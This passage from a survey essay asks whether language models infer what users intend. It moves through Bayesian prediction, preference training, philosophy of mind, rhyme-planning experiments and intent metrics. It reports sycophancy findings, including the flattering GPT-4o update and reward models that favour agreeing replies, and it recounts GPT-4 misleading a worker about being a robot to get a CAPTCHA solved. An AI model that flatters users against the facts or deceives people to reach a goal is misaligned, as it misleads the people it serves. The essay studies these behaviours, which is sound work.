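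Xie and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the model has fitted its training data exactly and the right concept is sufficiently different from the others. They also built a small artificial language with hidden concepts and trained networks on it. The networks could learn from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Theorists still assume that text has hidden concepts behind it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), for example, gives every document a latent context.

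However, the formula is a rule of probability that holds for any variable in place of $z$, even one unrelated to the request. It also holds for a program that looks up its replies in a table. So the formula describes an ideal predictor's replies, but leaves open whether a network calculates anything like $P(z \mid \text{message})$ to produce them. Andreas's probe and intervention are evidence that a small network made such a calculation in an artificial world.

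Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend comparing a model with the ideal solution to its task, as psychologists have long done with people. They hold that predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events it describes, not only about which words go together. The comparison is useful even if a model only roughly approximates the ideal, because it shows where the model departs from the ideal and another explanation is needed.

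### A table for Friday

On a Thursday evening, a user types "Book a table for Friday" to an assistant that can make reservations. She probably means tomorrow, but then she might have been expected to say "tomorrow". Suppose that, given everything in the conversation, the probability is 0.7 that she means this Friday and 0.3 that she means Friday of next week. Suppose also that anyone who knew which she meant would simply book it. The formula then gives

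$$P(\text{books this Friday}) = 1 \times 0.7 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.7$$

and, in the same way, 0.3 for next Friday. If the program samples its reply from these probabilities, it books next Friday in 30% of runs.

The model has inferred the chances of each reading exactly right, but sampling then picks between the readings at random. Out of 100 users who send this message in the same circumstances, 70 want this Friday, and 49 of them get the right table. So do 9 of the 30 who want next Friday, which makes 58 in all. A clerk who always booked this Friday, never considering that anybody might mean next week, would satisfy 70.

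A user might not notice that the outcome was due to chance. Once the model has written "next", that word is part of the text it continues, so the rest of the reply will normally fit it, with the right date and perhaps a remark about planning ahead. Andreas makes the same point about his imagined authors. The model becomes committed to a set of beliefs as it draws each token, rather than starting with one.

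The program could take the most probable token every time, and the model would then match the clerk's 70. The other 30 users would still get the wrong table unless the model asked which Friday they meant, though asking also has a drawback.

The example also shows why it matters whom the model predicts. The 0.7 figure describes what users want. If clerks in the training text had nearly always taken "Friday" to mean the coming one, a perfect predictor of clerks would book this Friday nearly every time. Its replies would be no evidence that it represented what the other 30 users wanted.

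### How much inference prediction rewards

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a stronger version of the argument. It gives the example of an online transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict the answer accurately, an AI would have to predict those thoughts, which requires predicting how the professor understood the question and what the professor knows about physics. If an AI can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

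This claim is hard to dispute for an AI that gets such answers right. But training only lowers a model's total error, without requiring every answer to be right. It rewards inferring people's purposes to the extent that this lowers the error more than anything else the model could learn instead.

The Friday example shows roughly how much a model gains in training by inferring intent. A model that has no idea which Friday people mean gives each reading a probability of 0.5, and the token that settles the date adds 0.69 to its total pretraining loss, which measures prediction error. For a model that has learned the correct probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, the token adds 0.61 on average. If the reply is 40 tokens long and the other 39 are much the same either way, the improvement is about 0.002 per token. The loss gives the date no more weight than a comma. Small improvements add up over trillions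 of tokens, and the purpose of a longer text affects far more than one word of it. Still, a mistake that matters a lot to the person asking may increase the loss only slightly.

A model can also predict well by relying on a cue in the wording, as with the stock phrase about the salt. Suppose people who write "tonight or tomorrow" a few lines earlier almost always mean this Friday. A model that has learned to connect the two phrases will then predict as well as one that works out what the user is planning, except when the user has just explained that she can't manage tonight or tomorrow.

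There is some evidence that models rely on such cues. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly available models, from pretrained ones to finished assistants. They added one sentence before each question and measured how far it moved the model towards the answer it named. A sensible reader would give weight to "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B", but not to "One of the listed options is B", which gives no information about which option is right. The second sentence had between half and all of the effect of the first. Much of the professor's effect therefore came from the appearance of the letter B rather than from the models weighing an expert's testimony, and testing only the professor's opinion would not have shown this. The source also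 mattered, since even the models with no post-training responded more to a professor than to a stranger who usually gets these things wrong.

Andreas gives another reason the inference may fail, which is that nobody specifies the hidden variable for the model. Decades of attempts to make programs discover grammar from plain text have shown how easily they learn the wrong hidden structure. A few dozen labelled examples helped greatly in that field, and he suggests that labelling even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help in a similar way.

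The argument from prediction therefore gives reason to expect that models will sometimes infer a writer's purpose, especially where the purpose affects a lot of text and no simpler cue predicts that text as well. It doesn't guarantee that a model will infer the purpose in any particular case, or act on it after inferring it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models often represent a sender's intent without acting on it in their replies.

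### What post-training changes

Some of these gaps are what post-training is for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their remedy, which they applied to GPT-3, became the model for later assistants:

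1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several replies to each of a further set of prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any reply a score for how much the contractors would like it.
3. The researchers trained the language model to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1.

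The contractors preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A bigger network that predicts text better is therefore not necessarily better at doing what people ask. But when the researchers put a carefully written introduction before each request to GPT-3, the contractors preferred InstructGPT only 71% of the time. GPT-3 evidently already had some ability to do what people ask, and the right introduction could bring it out.

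The method explicitly brings people's purposes into training for the first time, since Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. But the contractors were also guessing, because they hadn't written most of the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that their guesses could differ from what users wanted. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They also had instructions to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, so the training left out some of the requests whose purpose is hardest to infer.

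We can follow the effect of the rankings on the Friday example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of step 3:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{reply}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{reply}) \times e^{\beta r}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The reward model's score for the reply is $r$, and $\beta$ is larger the harder the training pushes towards high scores. The difference between two replies' scores reflects how often raters prefer one to the other. Suppose that raters are split exactly as users are, with 70% preferring the reply that books this Friday. The scores then differ by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The probability of booking this Friday rises from 0.70 to 0.84 with $\beta = 1$, and to 0.97 with $\beta = 3$. With $\beta = 3$, the trained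 model satisfies about 69 users in 100 instead of 58 because it gives the majority's preferred reply more often, without having learned anything new about what any of them wanted.

People disagree about whether a model with this training is still predicting text. The website If Anyone Builds It argues that reinforcement learning adds "steering". ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word, but it will often steer towards another punchline because its training discouraged swearing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account closer to Andreas's, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

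The two accounts overlap, because if the Assistant is a character who tries to give people what they want, a model can't predict the Assistant's next line very well without some idea of what the user wants. The accounts would diverge if post-training rewarded a model for something no such character would do. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and mentions that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025.

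### Satisfying people and seeming to

Defenders of preference training can say that it targets a user's satisfaction, whereas pretraining aimed only at likely text. One objection is that raters judge a reply before anybody has acted on it. They reward what looks satisfying when they read it, and a reply can look satisfying by agreeing with people. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong.

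On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it rated it well.

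Shapira and colleagues' formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the user instead asks for a table on "Friday the 12th", when the 12th is a Saturday. Before preference training, the model confirms the booking without comment in 40% of replies and points out the mistake in the other 60%. Suppose also that 70% of raters don't check a calendar and prefer the confirmation. With $\beta = 3$, the trained model confirms the impossible date 89% of the time. If 70% of raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have reduced that to 5%. The training that taught the model to choose the likelier Friday will also strengthen any mistake that raters tend to like.

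Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour sycophantic replies. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

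Sycophancy doesn't necessarily come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before the preference stage, the models had already reached at least 92% of their later level of sycophancy. The preference stage raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models are small, and they learned partly from example replies written by other models that had undergone preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them indirectly. But that influence can't explain why models with only pretraining sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

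Andreas's argument suggests an explanation, though Yang and colleagues don't test it. In the opinion test, a user describes her background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions is right. A model that has only learned to continue text may infer what sort of person wrote this and continue as that person would. If so, it has made a good inference about the user but answered as she would, when she was asking for someone else's view.

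Yao and colleagues also found two separate habits. The first, giving some weight to a claim in the prompt, appeared in every model they tested, including those with only pretraining. The second, giving up a correct answer when the user objected, came largely from post-training. After the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained assistants abandoned more than half of those they had held least firmly. In one model family, though, the second habit was strongest after training on example replies, and preference training reduced it. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models readily gave up their answers, but the rebuttals used in that study became steadily more forceful and ended with citations. An objection alone is a better test of mere compliance because it gives no reason to change an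 answer.

Agreeing with the user is sometimes appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human preferences and checked whether the user was right. Preferred replies were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The exceptions depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, clearly favoured replies that agreed. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project that samples people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured replies that didn't agree with such claims.

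Chatbot Arena voters rate replies to their own messages. Unlike Ouyang's contractors, they know what they wanted, so they should be better judges of whether a reply served their purpose. But they also share any mistake in the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings will produce more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people. Ouyang's data and the Arena data differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this. If the conjecture is right, developers would have to choose between raters who must guess the purpose of a message and raters who know it but prefer replies that agree with them.

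Giving a model more information about a user has a similar drawback. A description of the user should help the model infer what she wants by narrowing down $z$ in the formula. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before her message, 14 models inappropriately agreed with her about 7 percentage points more often on average.

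## The view that the right behaviour and inner organisation are enough

Suppose an assistant has worked for the same user for a year and nearly always does what she wants, even when she words her requests badly. Suppose also that engineers can trace how it arrives at its replies. Several philosophers and psychologists think there would then be no further question about whether it really understands her. Some of them hold that understanding consists only in the right pattern of behaviour, while others also require a certain organisation inside the system.

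### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires

A person playing chess against a computer predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, then asking which move would make sense. She doesn't calculate what every transistor will do or read the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behaviour from assumed beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*. He held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires.

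Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, came to a related view by imagining someone who has to interpret a completely unknown language. She can't discover what the speakers' words mean without assuming something about what they believe, so she works out both together by assuming that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings.

Philosophers call this family of views *interpretationism*. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system needn't be conscious or intelligent, and no particular part of it has to correspond to a belief, so even very simple creatures might qualify. An assistant that books a train, notices that the user will miss her connection and suggests an earlier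 train behaves as if it wanted her to arrive on time. If nothing explains its behaviour better, interpretationism implies that it does want her to arrive on time.

Davidson's version is harder for a chatbot to satisfy, because his interpreter relies on seeing what the speaker is reacting to, and a chatbot and its user rarely share surroundings. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan also urges caution. Nobody is misled when people say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but the same habit is riskier with language models, because they behave so much like people and work so differently. Shanahan doesn't rule out ascribing beliefs to such a system, but he wants people to look at how it works first.

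The classic objection to judging understanding by behaviour alone is Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, now called Blockhead, that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. Nobody could build it, because even with only 20 sensible sentences to choose from at each turn, there would be about $10^{26}$ conversations of 20 turns. But it would talk perfectly, and few people would say that it understood anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they write text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's objection to the theory still stands, because if Blockhead is possible even in principle, good behaviour isn't enough for understanding.

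Blockhead would always give the user what she wanted, but it would only be looking up an entry in its table. Whoever filled in the table would have had to work out her purpose in advance.

Cappelen and Dever argue that chatbots must have beliefs because they answer questions, and their argument needs no general theory of belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) contrast this argument with their own approach, which starts from existing theories of the mind and checks whether models meet the conditions those theories set.

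The weak point of the direct route is the word "answer". People say that a cash machine asks for a PIN without thinking it is curious. A sceptic can accept that chatbots answer questions in this thin sense, or can argue in reverse that chatbots have no beliefs, so they don't answer questions but only produce text that people use as answers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that chatbots, unlike cash machines, respond to follow-up questions and withdraw mistakes, but then the argument would again depend on the details of the behaviour. The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose a middle category, *proto-assertion*, based on how children come to make assertions. In their abstract, on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams*, they present it as a way to do justice to the arguments on both sides.

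### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald base their case for intentions on a narrower kind of behaviour. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending a version of this idea, which they call *bibliotechnism*, that adds the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

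A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about the poet, even if the page blew into the copier. New sentences are harder to explain, but bibliotechnism can account for many of them. A program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from its data might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which nobody has written before. The sentence is false, so it must mean something, and it gets its meaning from the human sentences that supplied its words and structure. A program that drew single words at random could produce the same sentence by luck, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that it would then mean nothing, like letters formed in sand by the wind.

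Suppose a model draws a picture, makes up names for the things in it and then describes them by those names. Unlike ordinary names, these have no earlier use for the model to inherit. If the model had intentions, it would be easy to explain how the names refer to the things, because the model would have named them as a person names a boat. Interpretationists can accept this explanation, since they need no further proof that the model has intentions.

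The main objection is that somebody else's intentions could link the name to the thing in the picture. The user's intentions might do this, but the name would seem to refer to that thing even if another program had generated the request at random, and the developers have never heard of the name. A reader's interpretation is more promising, and in earlier work Cappelen and Dever proposed that the meaning of such text depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. The puzzle is also a problem for theories like Stone and Stojnić's, on which a word gets its meaning from its history among people, because a new name has no history. Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, an intention to name a shape in a drawing is very different from an intention to help the person who asked for it.

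### What has to be inside

One response to Blockhead is that the right behaviour has to come from the right internal states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for these states in the relations between concepts, an approach philosophers call *conceptual role* theory.

Their example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Anyone who knows the word "stamp" can follow these suggestions, though nobody considered them all when learning it. So knowing the word consists in knowing, roughly, that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered, rather than in knowing which objects the word refers to. A model can learn such relations from text, because people who had these concepts wrote the text. So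 we can't tell what a model's words mean from its training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

These relations help in working out what someone wants. A user who asks where to buy a stamp on a Sunday evening probably has a letter to send, so it may help her to know when the next collection is.

Critics reply that a web of relations could be complete and still not be about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection by imagining a language with the same statistics as English but different meanings. Piantadosi and Hill concede part of it. They accept that Bender and Koller's octopus, which doesn't know what a coconut looks like, has only part of the concept, just as people had only part of the concept of water before they knew its chemistry. They also accept that models lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use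 of words. This second concession matters more for requests, because someone who wants help with a letter can more easily put up with an assistant that wouldn't recognise a stamp than with one that doesn't know why people buy them.

Goldstein and Levinstein require two things, internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for internal representations from different theories. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, cause its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some kind of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

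Their case study is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists never mentioned a board, but the network nearly always produced legal moves, and probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters changed the activations to represent a different position, the network's moves changed to fit that position. The network had learned about the board because the board explained the moves, much as Andreas's network learned about authors.

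Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on the second requirement inconclusive. Someone who wants a quiet hotel room will ask for one at any hotel, however the receptionist phrases the question. If a model's choices change with the phrasing, a goal explains them poorly. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests real plans but doesn't prove that models have them. They also mention that models may be so unlike other minds that there is no fact about whether the word "belief" applies.

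Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sort of mechanism:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a *feature*, a direction in a model's activations, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge.
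- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects one concept to another as a matter of fact, such as Michael Jordan to basketball, and keeps up with changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many memorised facts with a rule that covers them. Some small networks memorise their training examples for a long time and then quite suddenly start to solve new ones, while becoming simpler inside.

The feature for the bridge affects what the model says. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use this result to answer the objection that any good predictor will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and that a correlate needn't be a concept. But they also stress that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments and crude shortcuts in the same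 network. So showing that a model has a concept of the bridge doesn't show that it used the concept to answer a particular visitor's question. The same will be true of any representation of what the visitor wanted.

### Whether grasping an intention requires having one

People often work out what others want by imagining what they would want in the same position, but there are other ways. A doctor can recognise a craving she has never felt, and the railway program recovered travellers' plans using only rules. Having no wants of its own therefore need not prevent a system from working out what someone else wants.

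Acting on a user's purpose may require more than working out what it is. A reply can run to hundreds of tokens, and something has to keep all of them directed at what the user wants. Whatever does this in a model would play part of the role that an intention plays in a person, whether or not the model wants anything in the ordinary sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, describes an example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4. The model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this, and it then misled the worker. The original aim came entirely from the people who set the task, but the model derived a smaller aim from it and chose its words to achieve that.

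A behavioural test can make this more exact. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition by which, to a first approximation, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is certain anyway. Suppose a user says he is having a heart attack and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If he adds that one is already on its way, and GPT-4 moves on to other advice, then by this definition it had intended to get him to call one. But in a case this familiar, a model could pass the test from the wording alone, because people who write that an ambulance is coming are seldom told to call one. To rule this out, researchers have to look inside the model.

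### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, whereas a program that chose each word without regard to later ones would not look for a rhyme until the end of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as the last word. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model ended the line with that word, even though it doesn't rhyme.

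Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. They devised a simpler test and ran it on 23 openly available models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights:

1. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for lines with another, such as "sick".
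2. They gave the model a new first line with the second rhyme and added 1.5 times this difference to its activations, at a single token near the end of the line.
3. They checked whether the model's next line ended with the new rhyme.
4. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word.

After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. In the last step, they produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance would explain, even though they no longer had access to what it was supposed to rhyme with. The earlier words in the line must therefore have been leading up to it. Similarly, in question answering,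 when Maar and colleagues steered a model towards an answer beginning with a consonant, it became more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an" before the answer.

These results leave some doubt about when the model selects a rhyme. All the models responded to steering on the last word of the first line, but only two sizes of Google's Gemma models responded strongly at the line break after it. Changing the activations of "wing" may only change which sound the model has to match, and the model could still select the rhyming word later. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise concludes that a distinct place for the plan appears only in models of particular sizes and designs.

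Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning: an internal representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, planned consistently in such cases. Switching off its features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an", but had almost no effect where the right word was the more common "a". In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

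Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found more planning, so the amount found depends on the measure. Both groups found that planning increases with model size, and the leading assistants are much larger than any of these models. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill thought such planning was probable but had no direct evidence. The couplets also illustrate what Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that a model can only predict tokens because its pretraining rewarded nothing else. Haiku wrote one token at a time, but it planned ahead to end a line with "rabbit".

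### Williams's five properties

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *Iwan Williams*, Iwan Williams examines two kinds of representation and how closely they resemble intentions. One is a plan for a rhyme, like the feature that made Haiku write "rabbit". The other is the *function vector*, a pattern of activations that carries a task. For example, a model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" continues with "down". When Eric Todd and colleagues extracted the pattern responsible and added it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare".

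Williams compares both with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman's work on planning.

| Property | In people | In the two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | A belief that there is beer in the fridge should match the fridge. An intention to put beer there should change it. | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | Someone can intend to snap her fingers now or to retire in thirty years. | A fairly strong case, though it is unclear how far ahead they reach |
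| Abstraction | A dancer may intend exact movements, and a job-seeker only to find something well paid. | A fairly strong case, though it is unclear how abstract they get |
| Commitment | An intention settles which of several conflicting desires to act on, and people don't drop it without a reason. | The poorest match |
| Planning | An intention to go on holiday leads to buying tickets and rules out other plans for that week. | A fairly strong case, mainly from the rhymes |

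The question of what the patterns are for complicates the idea of directive function. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors, so pumping is the heart's purpose as well as its effect. During pretraining, a network predicts existing text and writes nothing, so a pattern that later directs its writing might be a lucky side effect of learning to predict. Training that rewards a model for what it writes could give the pattern a purpose in the fuller sense.

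The more serious problem is that intending something requires committing to it. Somebody can want to visit both Denmark and Thailand next week, but she can't sensibly intend to visit both. When Haiku reached the end of the first line, features for "habit" and "grab it" were active as well as those for "rabbit", and all of them influenced the words that followed. Sampling made the final choice, so the line might have ended differently on another run. The model in the Friday example also hadn't committed to one option.

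Post-training may bring models closer to commitment. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models prompts that allowed many topics. Post-trained models, unlike those with only pretraining, had largely narrowed down the topic before they wrote the first token. If nearly all the probability is already on one topic, sampling has little effect on which topic the model writes about. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the post-trained models became less certain how to continue.

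Williams calls the overall result mixed and doubts that the question has a yes-or-no answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical. It finds no strong evidence of real agency or intentionality, and adds that even if Grindrod is right about what a model's words mean, the model may not be producing them intentionally. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general method of comparing an internal state with a list of functions and naming the state after the list it matches, and argues that behaviour has to come first. This seems right for requests, because a feature could meet all five criteria and still direct the reply towards something the user didn't ask for.

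### Disowning a word

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from something they meant to say. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can do the same. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it typically replied that the word was an accident.

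The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by checking its earlier activations, which held a prediction of its reply. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the conversation and added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model then tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the inserted reply didn't have a similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the change was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

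So something computed before the reply affects whether the model later accepts the reply as intended, as one would expect if the model kept a record of what it was about to say. But the added pattern may simply have given the sentence itself an association with bread. A model would then judge "bread" a sensible reply even if it were working out its answer afresh. Lindsey checked whether the models could still copy out the sentence correctly. This tests whether the pattern overwrote the words, but not whether it changed what the models associated with them.

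Critics have focused on another experiment in the same work, in which the Opus models noticed and named an added concept about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect such interference, but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to something irregular and then report it. One could ask the same about the inserted words. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can say when someone else has written part of their reply, but that the mechanism they use becomes active only just before they give their verdict. A person, by contrast, is normally aware of what she intends to say without being asked.

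### The network and the character

When a chatbot says "I meant to say that", it's not obvious what "I" refers to. The network that produces the assistant's lines can also produce a pirate's, or the user's. Shanahan treats the assistant as one of many characters that the network can play, as in the persona selection model. He developed this view from an essay by a writer called Janus, who described the network as a *simulator* that isn't any of its characters. "The assistant wants to help" could then be true in the way that "Hamlet wants revenge" is true, regardless of what the actor wants.

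Shanahan illustrates the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers accordingly. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't settled on one. If the person guessing gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, she may get a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier replies. So although the character has an object in mind, the network has only a range of objects that would fit.

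The role-play view gives no reason to doubt that a model works out what a user intends. A novelist can write that her detective solved a murder without solving one herself, because she also decides who did it. But if a real reader writes to the detective about a missing necklace, the novelist has to work out where it might be to write a useful reply. Similarly, the assistant can't identify a real user's purpose unless something in the network works it out. The role-play view does give a reason to be careful with claims about what the model wants, since wanting to help may belong only to the character it plays.

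The assistant may also be more than just another role the model can play. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured models' certainty by how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. Each of five post-trained models was more certain when continuing its own replies than when continuing another model's, and the pretrained version of one of them showed no such difference. The effect was greatest when the default assistant had both written the text and was continuing it. They take this as a sign that post-training moves a model from simulating the assistant towards acting as the assistant. However, models told to talk like pirates also recognised their own pirate text, and a model will be more certain of a character it has been trained on more. So far, the assistant seems to differ from other roles only in degree.

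### Where the three views disagree

A follower of Searle and an interpretationist could agree about every reply and activation and still disagree about whether a model understands, but more testable versions of the three views make different predictions. If a model only returns what usually follows similar wording, its reply should stay much the same when a detail changes the user's purpose but leaves the familiar phrases in place. If predicting text teaches a model about people's purposes, its reply should change wherever such details have helped with prediction, and its activations should carry information about the purpose even before post-training. The right replies across enough varied cases would satisfy an interpretationist, but those who require the right inner organisation would also need evidence that altering the information about purpose in the activations makes the reply suit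 a different purpose. Requests that fit several purposes provide another test. A model that only samples from an accurate prediction should guess each purpose about as often as users have it, but one committed to serving the user should choose the most likely one or ask her which she meant.

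## Whether replies follow the purpose or the wording

A traveller who is late for her flight might ask "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" She might also complain that Terminal B is a long way off, or ask how to reach the gate for flight 718. She wants the same thing each time, so a model that works out what she wants should give much the same answer. If she had two hours to spare and wanted lunch in Terminal B, the answer should change, even if most of her words stayed the same. The late traveller example comes from *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026), which turns this idea into a measurement.

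### Splitting up the variation in replies

Let $\tau(p)$ be the intent behind a prompt $p$, and let $\pi(\cdot \mid p)$ be the probabilities that a model gives to all its possible replies to that prompt. Kunievsky and Evans say that the model understands users' intent if it meets two conditions for every pair of prompts $p$ and $q$:

- **Consistency:** prompts with the same intent get the same probabilities, so $\pi(\cdot \mid p) = \pi(\cdot \mid q)$ whenever $\tau(p) = \tau(q)$.
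- **Sensitivity:** prompts with different intents get different probabilities, so $\pi(\cdot \mid p) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid q)$ whenever $\tau(p) \neq \tau(q)$.

No real model could pass this test exactly, because a slight change of wording might make it write "three" a little more often than "3", which no user would mind. The working version therefore relies on an evaluator, who decides which prompts share an intent and gives each reply a value, such as the number it contains. To pass, a model only needs to produce nearly the same distribution of values for prompts that share an intent.

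To measure how close a model comes, they ask it many questions whose answers are numbers and split the variance of its replies into three shares. With $v$ as the value of a reply, scaled so that the total variance is one, and $I$ as the intent, the shares are

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathrm{Var}_I\big(\mathrm{E}[v \mid I]\big)$$

$$\mathrm{AS} = \mathrm{E}_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(\mathrm{E}[v \mid p])\big]$$

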